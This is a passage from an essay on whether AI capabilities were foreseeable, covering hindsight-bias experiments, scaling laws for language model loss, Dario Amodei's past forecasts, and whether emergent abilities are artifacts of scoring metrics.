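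In three further experiments, Ofir and Mazursky (1997), in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, found that people showed the usual bias when an outcome was mildly or moderately surprising, but the reverse when it was highly surprising. They argue that strong surprise makes people aware that the outcome was far from anything they had known, so they cannot absorb it into their old beliefs without noticing.

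A highly surprising event can also come to look obvious, as GPT-3 apparently did. In *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, Pezzo (2003) proposed an explanation for both reactions and supported it with four experiments. In his account, an unexpected outcome makes people look for a reason it happened. If they find a good one, the event seems more foreseeable than it was. If they don't, some surprise remains, and hindsight bias shrinks or reverses.

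At least one case in AI fits Pezzo's account. From 2020 onwards, diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, displaced earlier image generators. Branwen wrote in 2022 that he had not seen anyone even try to explain why people should have expected this. GPT-3 had a ready explanation, and by his account people claimed to have foreseen it, but nobody made that claim about diffusion models, which had no such explanation. However, he is only one observer and was not testing Pezzo's account.

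People may also protect themselves by understating what they could have foreseen. Mark and Mellor (1991), in *Effect of self-relevance of an event on hindsight bias*, asked people how foreseeable a round of layoffs had been. Workers who had lost their jobs called it least foreseeable, workers who had kept theirs called it more foreseeable, and members of the local community called it most foreseeable. They all answered after the layoffs, so the study shows that the groups differed but not which group was right.

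Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, tested this in the laboratory with a stock-market game for two players and an observer. A player whose stock crashed judged the crash less foreseeable than the opponent and the observer did. Their judgments did not differ for any other kind of outcome, including a spectacular gain. Pezzo's results suggest that people may need to feel responsible for a bad outcome before they protect themselves by judging it unforeseeable.

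Roese and Vohs concluded that the evidence on unwelcome outcomes conflicts, with some researchers finding less hindsight bias after bad news and others finding more. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, for example, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. One proposed explanation for these mixed findings is that people who felt in control of a bad outcome say nobody could have known, while bystanders take comfort in believing they knew all along.

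These findings fit some claims about AI better than others. A developer whose model had helped criminals would be in roughly the same position as the player whose stock crashed. But many of the abilities that people call unforeseeable, such as learning from examples, were successes for their developers, and winners in the stock game did not play down how foreseeable their success had been. A developer who is pleased with a new ability and says "we never expected this" may have been surprised and unable to explain why it appeared, or may be telling the truth.

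Reverse hindsight bias is also unlikely to affect most people who repeat the claim that AI abilities were unforeseeable. They are mostly bystanders, and bystanders tend to make the opposite error of thinking they knew all along. If the claim has become stronger as it spread, a likelier cause is that writers dropped the qualifications, for example by changing "cannot always predict" to "cannot predict".

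Branwen's essay also contains a possible example of the reverse error. In 2022 he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Later that year ChatGPT came out, and its popularity drove them to give the public access. In a later note, he called this his most important wrong prediction but said he did not feel bad about it, because such moments "are impossible to predict" when ordinary people don't know in advance what it will take to convince them. He may be right about that, and the prediction was more about companies and the public than about what models could do. But "impossible" is a strong word to use about his own miss, and he offered no evidence that a better forecaster could not have put a fair probability on the change. One could infer from the pattern in the experiments that he was protecting his reputation,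 but his note doesn't show it.

### Forecasts that came true by luck

Even someone with a perfect memory and no bias can be misled by looking only for forecasts that succeeded. Suppose 200 people each publish ten vague predictions about AI, and each prediction has a 2% chance of coming true by luck. On average, 40 of the 2,000 predictions will come true. If the predictions succeed or fail independently, the actual number will be between roughly 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. Someone who searches only for successes will find about 40 impressive quotations and miss the 1,960 or so predictions that failed.

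Some authors will look skilled by chance alone. Each has an 18% chance of at least one hit, so about 37 of the 200 will have one or more, and about three will have at least two. Loose wording produces more hits. If people read each prediction generously enough to give it a 5% chance, the expected number of hits rises to 100.

The remedy is to count every prediction the same people made, but nobody has a complete list, and the 2% is a guess. A smaller check is to read one forecaster's whole list, such as the one in Branwen's 2022 essay. He made many forecasts for the following two years and later assessed a good number of them himself. He judged it "largely true" that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data, and noted that his forecast of AI-generated music had come true. He also recorded that large visual models had not been shown to solve the problem of deliberately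 misleading images, although he had expected them to.

He had also predicted that there would probably be at least one shift that nobody saw coming, and he later decided that ChatGPT was probably it. ChatGPT therefore counts as a hit as well as his most important miss, though almost any surprise would have satisfied this forecast. In the same list he suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance. Since an AI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, he can look prescient or out of touch depending on whether someone quotes only that remark or only his forecast about large companies.

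Selective quotation can also make a development look unforeseeable. Someone who wants GPT-3 to seem unexpected can quote the people who called the paper disappointing and leave out anyone who expected more. Such quotes are easy to find, because an archive of 2,000 opinions will contain plenty of confident dismissals whatever happens later.

### Warnings that stand out only afterwards

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States, although American officials had received many warning signs. In her 1962 book she argued that relevant signals are far easier to tell from irrelevant ones after the event. Beforehand, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Fischhoff, who says the book strongly influenced his early research, later wrote in an introduction entitled *Hindsight bias* that the bias led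 people to blame the navy's commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals hidden among irrelevant ones.

Fischhoff had seen a small version of this in the Gurkha experiment. He asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how important each statement in the passage had been in deciding the war. One statement was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who had read that the British won gave it an average rating of 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. The statement seemed more important to students who had read about an outcome it could explain.

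The same happens with old papers on AI. A remark from 2018 that a model seemed to pick up a task from its prompt now reads like a prediction of GPT-3. At the time it would have been one of thousands of remarks about tricks that worked on some model, and most of those tricks led nowhere. A reader who acted on all 2,000 predictions in the example would have been wrong 98% of the time, so nobody could fairly blame a reader for overlooking one of the 40 correct ones.

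Blaming someone for missing a warning is fairer if the warning stood out for some reason other than its later success, such as an argument that people could check or an author with a good record. It also matters whether the reader could get the text, whether reading such things was part of the job, and how much effort a check would have taken compared with what was at stake. Roese and Vohs describe a doctor accused of missing a tumour on an early X-ray, where a colleague who has a later X-ray testifies against her. It would be unreasonable to expect her to have seen what only the later image made clear, but she would have little excuse if the early image had shown a plain shadow that her colleagues routinely noticed.

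By this standard, failing to read a finding is harder to excuse than failing to read a forecast. Anyone with access to an existing model can often test a reported ability within days, but readers have to judge a forecast about a model that nobody has built by its reasoning. A company that is about to release a model to millions of people also has a stronger reason to look for reports of dangerous abilities than a student who works on something else.

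Fischhoff thought that when a system is bound to produce some errors, it is unfair and self-defeating to punish people for them without admitting this and improving the system. Wohlstetter similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that plans have to work without certainty.

### Who gains from each error

Each of the main groups in the debate can profit from either error.

| Group | Gain if people think nobody could have foreseen an ability | Gain if people think it was foreseeable |
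|---|---|---|
| Developers | Less blame for harm, and a more remarkable product | Credit for vision, which helps to raise money |
| Safety advocates | A reason to test widely and move slowly | More weight for warnings they gave earlier |
| Critics of AI companies | A sign that the companies do not understand what they sell | Grounds to call an advance mere engineering, or a harm negligent |
| Forecasters | An excuse for misses | A reputation for insight |

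The table is an inference from people's interests. None of the sources here shows that a developer, advocate, critic or forecaster misjudged the past to get one of these gains. Every group could gain from erring in either direction, so knowing where a person works isn't enough to predict which way they will err. For example, a developer might tell investors that it foresaw the abilities and tell regulators that nobody could have foreseen them.

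People can also make self-serving errors without a motive. Fischhoff's students had no stake in the Gurkha war, yet they judged whichever ending they had read to be more likely. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern in their pooled studies pointed to ordinary limits of thinking and memory, rather than motives, as the main cause. A researcher who wrongly remembers predicting GPT-3, or a developer who wrongly remembers having had no idea, may therefore be sincere. Showing a motive would take something like an internal company forecast, made before a release, that contradicts what the company told the public afterwards.

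## What scaling laws predicted and what their advocates expected

The researchers who bet early on scale (larger models, more training data and more computing power) have the best claim to have foreseen modern language models. Some of them published formulas before GPT-3 came out. These formulas forecast GPT-3's loss very well but did not forecast its abilities, as the advocates of scaling have mostly admitted.

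### From error curves to a law for language models

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how AI systems' errors shrink as their training data grows. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, took existing systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained versions of each on 0.1% of its data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, looked for the best model size at each step, and scored the results on data they had held back. In all four fields the errors fitted a power law:

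error = a × m^b

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. For German-to-English translation, b was about −0.128. Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by about 8.5%, since 2^−0.128 is about 0.915. Halving the error takes about 225 times as much data.

A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend. The law stops holding at both extremes, because with very little data a system does hardly better than guessing, and with enough data its errors approach a floor that no system can get below.

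In 2017, extending a scaling trend could forecast an ability. A translation system did one job and its error rate measured how well it did that job, so a company could estimate how much data a better translator would need. Extending the trend no longer forecast particular abilities once researchers applied the method to general language models, which are trained only to predict text but then do many different jobs.

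In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained models with about a thousand to over a billion parameters on text from web pages, and found that loss followed separate power laws for model size, dataset size and training compute.

| Quantity | Fitted law for loss L | Loss after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
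| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 70% of its old value |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 65% of its old value |
| Computing power, C | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 79% of its old value |

Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Each law holds only while the other quantities don't limit the model's performance. For example, a hundredfold increase in parameters brings the full gain only if there is enough text to train them on.

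Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain the laws, and they acknowledged that this made it hard to know when the laws could be trusted. They also calculated that the laws contradict each other at very large scale, and so must fail at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, though they thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

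OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether the power law would continue to hold. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that it did for two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. Kaplan and colleagues had published a formula, stated its conditions and named the scale at which they expected it to fail. Although they gave no probability, this was a very strong trend forecast.

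### What the formula gives for a hundred times the computing power

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, list the law that fits the GPT-3 results:

L = (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048

This is the same as L = 2.57 × C^−0.048. A model trained with 10 petaflop-days has a loss of about 2.30, and one trained with 1,000 petaflop-days has a loss of about 1.84, which is 20% lower. Any hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, because 100^−0.048 is about 0.80.

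A loss of 2.30 means that the model gave the right next token a probability of about 10%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.84 means about 16%. Halving the loss would take nearly 1.9 million times the computing power.

The same calculation works for GPT-3. All eight versions were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest took roughly 135 times as much computation to train as the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which is close to GPT-2's size. By the formula, that lowers loss by 21%, and this reduction corresponds to all the improvements over the smaller model that astonished people.

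Other researchers have found similar slopes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) separately estimates that loss falls roughly as C^−1/20, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports approximate power laws for ordinary language models. These laws are still curves fitted to a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a general version that adds a constant for the lowest possible loss, and warns that the law should be treated as a local description, not as a universal theorem.

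Even the scaling laws' advice on how to balance model size and data needed correcting. By the fit in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, a developer with 100 times the computing power should use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. By September 2023, Amodei was saying in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, that both should grow with the square root of computing power, which means ten times as much of each.

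### No term in the formula stands for an ability

Computing power goes into the formula and loss comes out. Nothing in between stands for translation, arithmetic or programming.

A model can get much better at one skill with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.01, but this lowers its average loss by only 2.29 divided by 10,000, or about 0.0002, which is too small to notice on an average of about 2.

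Near the end of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which gives no hint of the technologies behind it. Some of OpenAI's own researchers had thus warned in print, four months before the company announced GPT-3, that larger models might change in kind. The warning doesn't count as an ability forecast because it named no ability, but it does show that they expected surprises.

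### Four features of large models

Ganguli and colleagues based their 2022 paper on this gap between loss and ability. Several of them, including Kaplan and Amodei, had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. They argued that four features distinguish large generative models.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" used "smooth general scaling" to mean that, as scale increases, loss falls predictably and average performance over many tasks tends to improve. A company can therefore calculate the cost of reaching a given loss, which makes a very large model a safer investment. The paper suggested that this helped to explain why so many companies were building such models. A footnote added that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth progress on any particular task.

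"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" used "abrupt specific scaling" to mean that a score on one task can stay low through many model sizes and then rise sharply. Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, it cited DeepMind's Gopher. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, little better than guessing, while the full version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. The paper explained that any one task is a tiny slice of what a model does, so the score on that task can jump while overall performance improves smoothly.

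A language model can have an ability that nobody knows about, because people can type anything into it and nobody finds out what it can do in a field until someone asks. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested models on a task for which they thought nobody should use a language model: predicting from short descriptions whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program already known for racial bias. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

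This is good evidence that models have abilities nobody has asked about, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted them. Accuracy rose with model size, so a researcher who had thought of the question could have tested small models and extended the trend.

Because a model's outputs are open-ended, any single answer is hard to predict, even when the question is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, an Anthropic assistant listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. The average toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with model size, so the average was again easier to forecast than a single case.

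In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues made a forecast of the kind their introduction called impossible. They asked models of different sizes to predict how people would rate films. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. They extended this trend and calculated that a language model would match the specialised system at 800 trillion parameters, over 4,500 times the size of GPT-3. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years. This is a dated forecast because it specifies an ability, a level and a scale, but it gives no probability.

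### Is an ability like the weather on one day?

Ganguli and colleagues compared specific abilities to daily weather, and Amodei did the same a year later. The comparison is partly sound. If the temperature on a single day typically differed from normal by 5 degrees, and each day varied independently, the average over 90 days would typically differ by only 5/√90, or about half a degree. Loss is similarly steady because it averages over an enormous number of tokens.

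The comparison with weather fails in two ways. Warm and cold days scatter around a seasonal average, while most abilities that researchers have measured improve as loss falls. People also forecast tomorrow's weather from today's. The equivalent for AI is to forecast a large model's score on a task from smaller models' scores on the same task.

In a 2020 post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden plotted the scores of GPT-3's eight versions on many benchmarks against their loss. Most of the lines looked fairly straight and rose at similar rates, even though the tasks were very different. The main exceptions were unscrambling words, arithmetic, and a reasoning test called Adversarial NLI. He pointed out that the similarity came partly from selection, because researchers had chosen benchmarks of about the right difficulty for the models of the time. He drew the lines after seeing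 GPT-3's results, but he also extended them to models that did not yet exist. Finnveden (2023) collected this post with two follow-ups that compared his lines with the results of newer models, including GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* describes a stricter test. The researchers fitted curves to the results of smaller models, then measured how far off the predictions were for larger models they had held back. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which each pool many separate tasks, were fairly predictable from computing power. The weather comparison would lead one to expect this, since a pooled score is an average.

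Performance on a single task is harder to predict, but the evidence does not show that predicting it is hopeless. A better comparison might be the climate of one town. Most towns warm roughly in step with the world, a few do not, and a forecaster with a town's own records can do better than one with only the world average.

The relevant records here are scores on the task itself. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the standard power laws for loss cannot accurately model performance on tasks. They instead used a two-step method that predicts an intermediate quantity from a model's size and data, then predicts the model's score from that quantity. Researchers were still comparing forecasting methods in 2025, when Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested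 six of them on AI agents. Some of the six predicted scores directly from computing power or release date.

### What the advocates of scaling said, and when

Amodei has the fullest record of any early advocate. He co-authored the papers by Kaplan et al., Henighan et al. and Ganguli et al., and he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. But much of what people credit him with foreseeing comes from interviews he gave years later.

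In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that he had formed his views on scaling between 2014 and 2017, beginning at Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He added layers, trained for longer, put in more data and kept seeing the same patterns. At first he assumed that this was true only of speech. Evidence from the time supports part of this account. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and others in which a speech recogniser's errors fell as a power law as its training data grew.

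When Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), interviewed him again in February 2026, Amodei described an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he said he wrote in 2017. It held that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. He recalled these as:

- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
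- the length of training
- a training goal that can keep scaling
- two points about keeping the calculations numerically stable.

He said the document was not specifically about language models, and he named no particular abilities when he summarized it. He also said that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. The error is small, and he was speaking from memory.

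The first public text in this line of work is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which Amodei wrote with Danny Hernandez. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reported OpenAI's main finding in May 2018, that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Amodei and Hernandez made a hedged claim about a trend, that in many fields more computing power "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

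In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that, at the rate of progress at the time, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. His forecast gives a date, but only for hardware. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit computing power work best in the long run. Amodei regards this as basically his own hypothesis. Neither text includes a forecast of which abilities language models would gain.

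The most impressive forecast attributed to Amodei is also the hardest to check. In early 2025, at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he recalled that he and others had predicted in 2019 that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code, converse like human beings and know as much as people do (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). If he had published that list in 2019, it would have been a very good forecast with a verifiable date. In the January 2020 paper, however, he and his co-authors wrote only that they expected larger models to perform better and to learn more efficiently. He also told Patel in 2026 that in 2019 he had thought scaling was "a 50/50 thing".

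His comments about programming make this recollection harder to judge. In the 2023 interview with Midha, he said that GPT-3's ability to write Python code had "really surprised" him. The programs were simple, but some were new, and he estimated that Python made up only 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected. He concluded at the time that the ability would grow enormously with more data and computing power. He could have expected models to help with code by 2024 and still been surprised to see the first signs in 2020. He may also remember the expectation as firmer than it was, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did.

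In their 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei whether anyone could predict the loss at which a given ability would emerge. Amodei said that loss was predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He gave the examples of when models would learn arithmetic and when they would learn to code. He also said he had misjudged how long scaling would keep producing gains. In 2020 he had thought that models might already have grasped the essence of language, and had wondered whether further scaling was the most efficient path.

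By February 2026 he thought that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. Models had moved from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a university student and then towards professional work. He made an exception for programming, by then the field in which models had advanced furthest, saying "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." In his 2023 account, too, he had foreseen the general level of ability but not the particular skill.

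Amodei did put a date on an ability once he could see it growing. At the CFR event in 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it perhaps within a year. In 2026 he said that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it a very weak criterion. He had not said in 2025 whose code he meant, so listeners could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

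| Date | Statement | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Moravec: hardware fit for humanlike robots in the 2020s | Trend forecast with a date | Published then |
| 2017 or 2018 | Amodei: progress depends on a few inputs that can be scaled up | Trend forecast | Recollection, 2026 |
| May 2018 | Amodei and Hernandez: more computing power seems to bring better performance | Trend forecast, loosely worded | Published then |
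| 2019 | Amodei: by about 2024, models will converse like people and help with code | Dated forecast, if he made it | Recollection, 2025 |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues: loss will follow a stated formula | Trend forecast with a scale | Published then |
| Early 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Dated forecast without a probability | Transcript |

His admissions of surprise are also recollections. They are a little more credible than the successes he recalls, because a man with a reputation for foresight has less reason to invent them, though a chief executive can benefit from describing his products as astonishing.

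### Does a good forecast of loss already contain the abilities?

Someone who trusts trends can answer that loss and ability are not separate. A model that has to predict the next word after "two plus two equals" does better if it can add. Amodei made this argument to Patel in 2023 when he explained why he had bet on language. To predict a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, a model has to keep track of what each believes. On this argument, such abilities have to appear if loss keeps falling.

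Henighan and colleagues express this argument mathematically by writing loss as a floor plus a remainder. Under certain assumptions, the floor is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. The remainder measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities. If the remainder fell to zero, the model would continue any text just as the people who wrote such texts would, including people doing sums, translating or writing programs. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* uses a related argument to estimate how much computing power would be enough to automate a task.

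The argument seems right about where scaling leads, but it doesn't establish when. Its estimate of the computing power needed is an upper bound, since a model may learn a task with far less than it would need to imitate people perfectly. It is also unknown how close language models are to the floor on prediction error. Henighan and colleagues could estimate that floor for images and video, but not for text, even with results from the largest GPT-3 models.

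Their experiments with images show another difficulty. When the researchers trained the models further to classify photographs, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had flattened out near its floor. A forecast based only on that loss would have underestimated the gains from scale.

Still, people who trusted the trend made better predictions than some who watched a single benchmark. In early 2020 another group of researchers noted that doubling a model's size had raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without being shown any solved examples, 8 points above the previous record, and did better still when given some. The sceptics had extrapolated from two models built by different teams,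 while OpenAI had results from a long series of its own models.

To predict GPT-3's abilities in January 2020, a forecaster who had Kaplan and colleagues' formula would also have needed a list of tasks and the scores of small models on each. If scores on a task were already rising with model size, the forecaster could have fitted a second curve relating loss to score and roughly estimated the score of a model of GPT-3's size. This method would not have worked for tasks on which every small model scored no better than chance, because there was no trend to extend.

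## Emergent abilities: how definitions and metrics create surprise

The usual evidence that nobody can foresee what the next model will do comes from tasks that every small model fails but a much larger one does well on. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. How surprising they are depends partly on how a writer defines the word and partly on how researchers score the answers.

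### Five senses of one word

According to Berti and colleagues, George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1877, and the physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson argued that large collections of particles have new properties that nobody could work out by extrapolating from a few.

Wei, Tay and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, and they collected examples from other researchers' results. They described the change as sharp, with scores staying close to random guessing until models reach some critical size and then rising well above chance. They also wrote that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict the ability.

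Wei and colleagues introduced this last claim with the word "thus", but it does not follow from their definition. An ability can be missing from every small model even though another measurement of those models shows progress toward it. Wei and colleagues also called these tasks unpredictable for an unrelated reason, which is that developers do not explicitly include them in pre-training. Some researchers use "emergent" only in this second sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists studies that called legal reasoning, analogies and an understanding of numbers emergent simply because nobody had trained models for them.

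GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers shows how much depends on the sense.

| Sense of "emergent" | Does GPT-3's addition qualify? | Could someone have anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed in | Yes, OpenAI built a text predictor, not a calculator | Yes, engineers can expect results they did not design |
| Not explicitly trained for | Yes, although text from the web contains sums | Yes, by looking at the training text |
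| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Yes | Yes, if small models gave other signs of progress |
| Sharp | It depends on how researchers score the answers | Yes, water boils suddenly but at a known temperature |
| Unpredictable | Only if no available evidence pointed to it | No, by definition |

Suppose an engineer had predicted in 2019 that a large enough language model would learn to add. Addition would still be emergent in the sense that nobody designed it in, or that small models lacked it. But if "emergent" means unpredictable, the forecast would be evidence that addition was not emergent.

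Some scientists would define emergence without reference to surprise. Berti and colleagues prefer to call an ability emergent when a compact mechanism inside the network explains it. By that standard, neither a smooth nor an abrupt rise in test scores shows whether an ability is emergent. Researchers have not yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

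### The first reported jumps

The best-known example is arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 still got 92% of the answers wrong. If the ability was present by then, the rise to 80% accuracy at 175 billion parameters was growth in something OpenAI's researchers could already see. The published series had no model between these two sizes, so the results cannot show whether accuracy jumped at one size or climbed steadily.

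The other standard example is MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which DeepMind's Gopher went from little better than guessing to 60%. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3 and Chinchilla, another DeepMind model. Averaged over the test's 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Chinchilla did so with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, though both were trained with similar amounts of computation.

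Such thresholds depend on how developers build a model as well as on the ability, so a forecast that specifies only a model's size is incomplete. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage at 13 billion. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to random, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, did better. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that better data or training could lower a threshold.

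One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, even at its largest size. The researchers who built GPT-3 suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled up PaLM, which reads in one direction as GPT-3 does, to 540 billion parameters, and it did better than guessing. Well-informed researchers had suspected the design, but a larger model of the same general kind was enough.

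### How a metric can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They started from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives the right token is

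p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

It rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and that the researcher gives a point only if every token is right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of a point is p multiplied by itself k times:

exact-match score ≈ p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, three models of increasing size might do as follows.

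| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 2 to 0.5, while the exact-match score on the same answers rises from almost zero to well over 50%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the curves from their simple model look much like the published ones.

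Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of a fully correct answer to each question has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. It then appears to lack the ability altogether, though it would probably answer about ten questions correctly on a test of 10,000.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. The usual scoring rule gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no points to full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

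### Tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two solved examples and then multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers or added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

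When tested on many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula p^k implies.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which scoring rules produced jumps in performance on BIG-Bench. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed any jump by a numerical criterion. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, 4 metrics did, and two of those, exact string match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for over 92% of the cases. When tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule were rescored with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

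The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, most jumps will fall under them whatever the cause. Rescoring LaMDA is a better test because only the metric changed. Berti and colleagues also object to the numerical criterion, which divides the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring models and requires a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

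Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced jumps deliberately by changing the metric. In one experiment, small image-recognition networks got steadily better at reading single handwritten digits. When the researchers counted a success only if a network read every digit in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Their conclusion has been retold in stronger form, as have claims of unpredictability. In Stanford HAI's article about the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper says that large language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

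Wei and colleagues, who reported the jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was falling even in small models whose scores stayed close to random. They still thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to pick a category. The falling loss also did not help them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

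### Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

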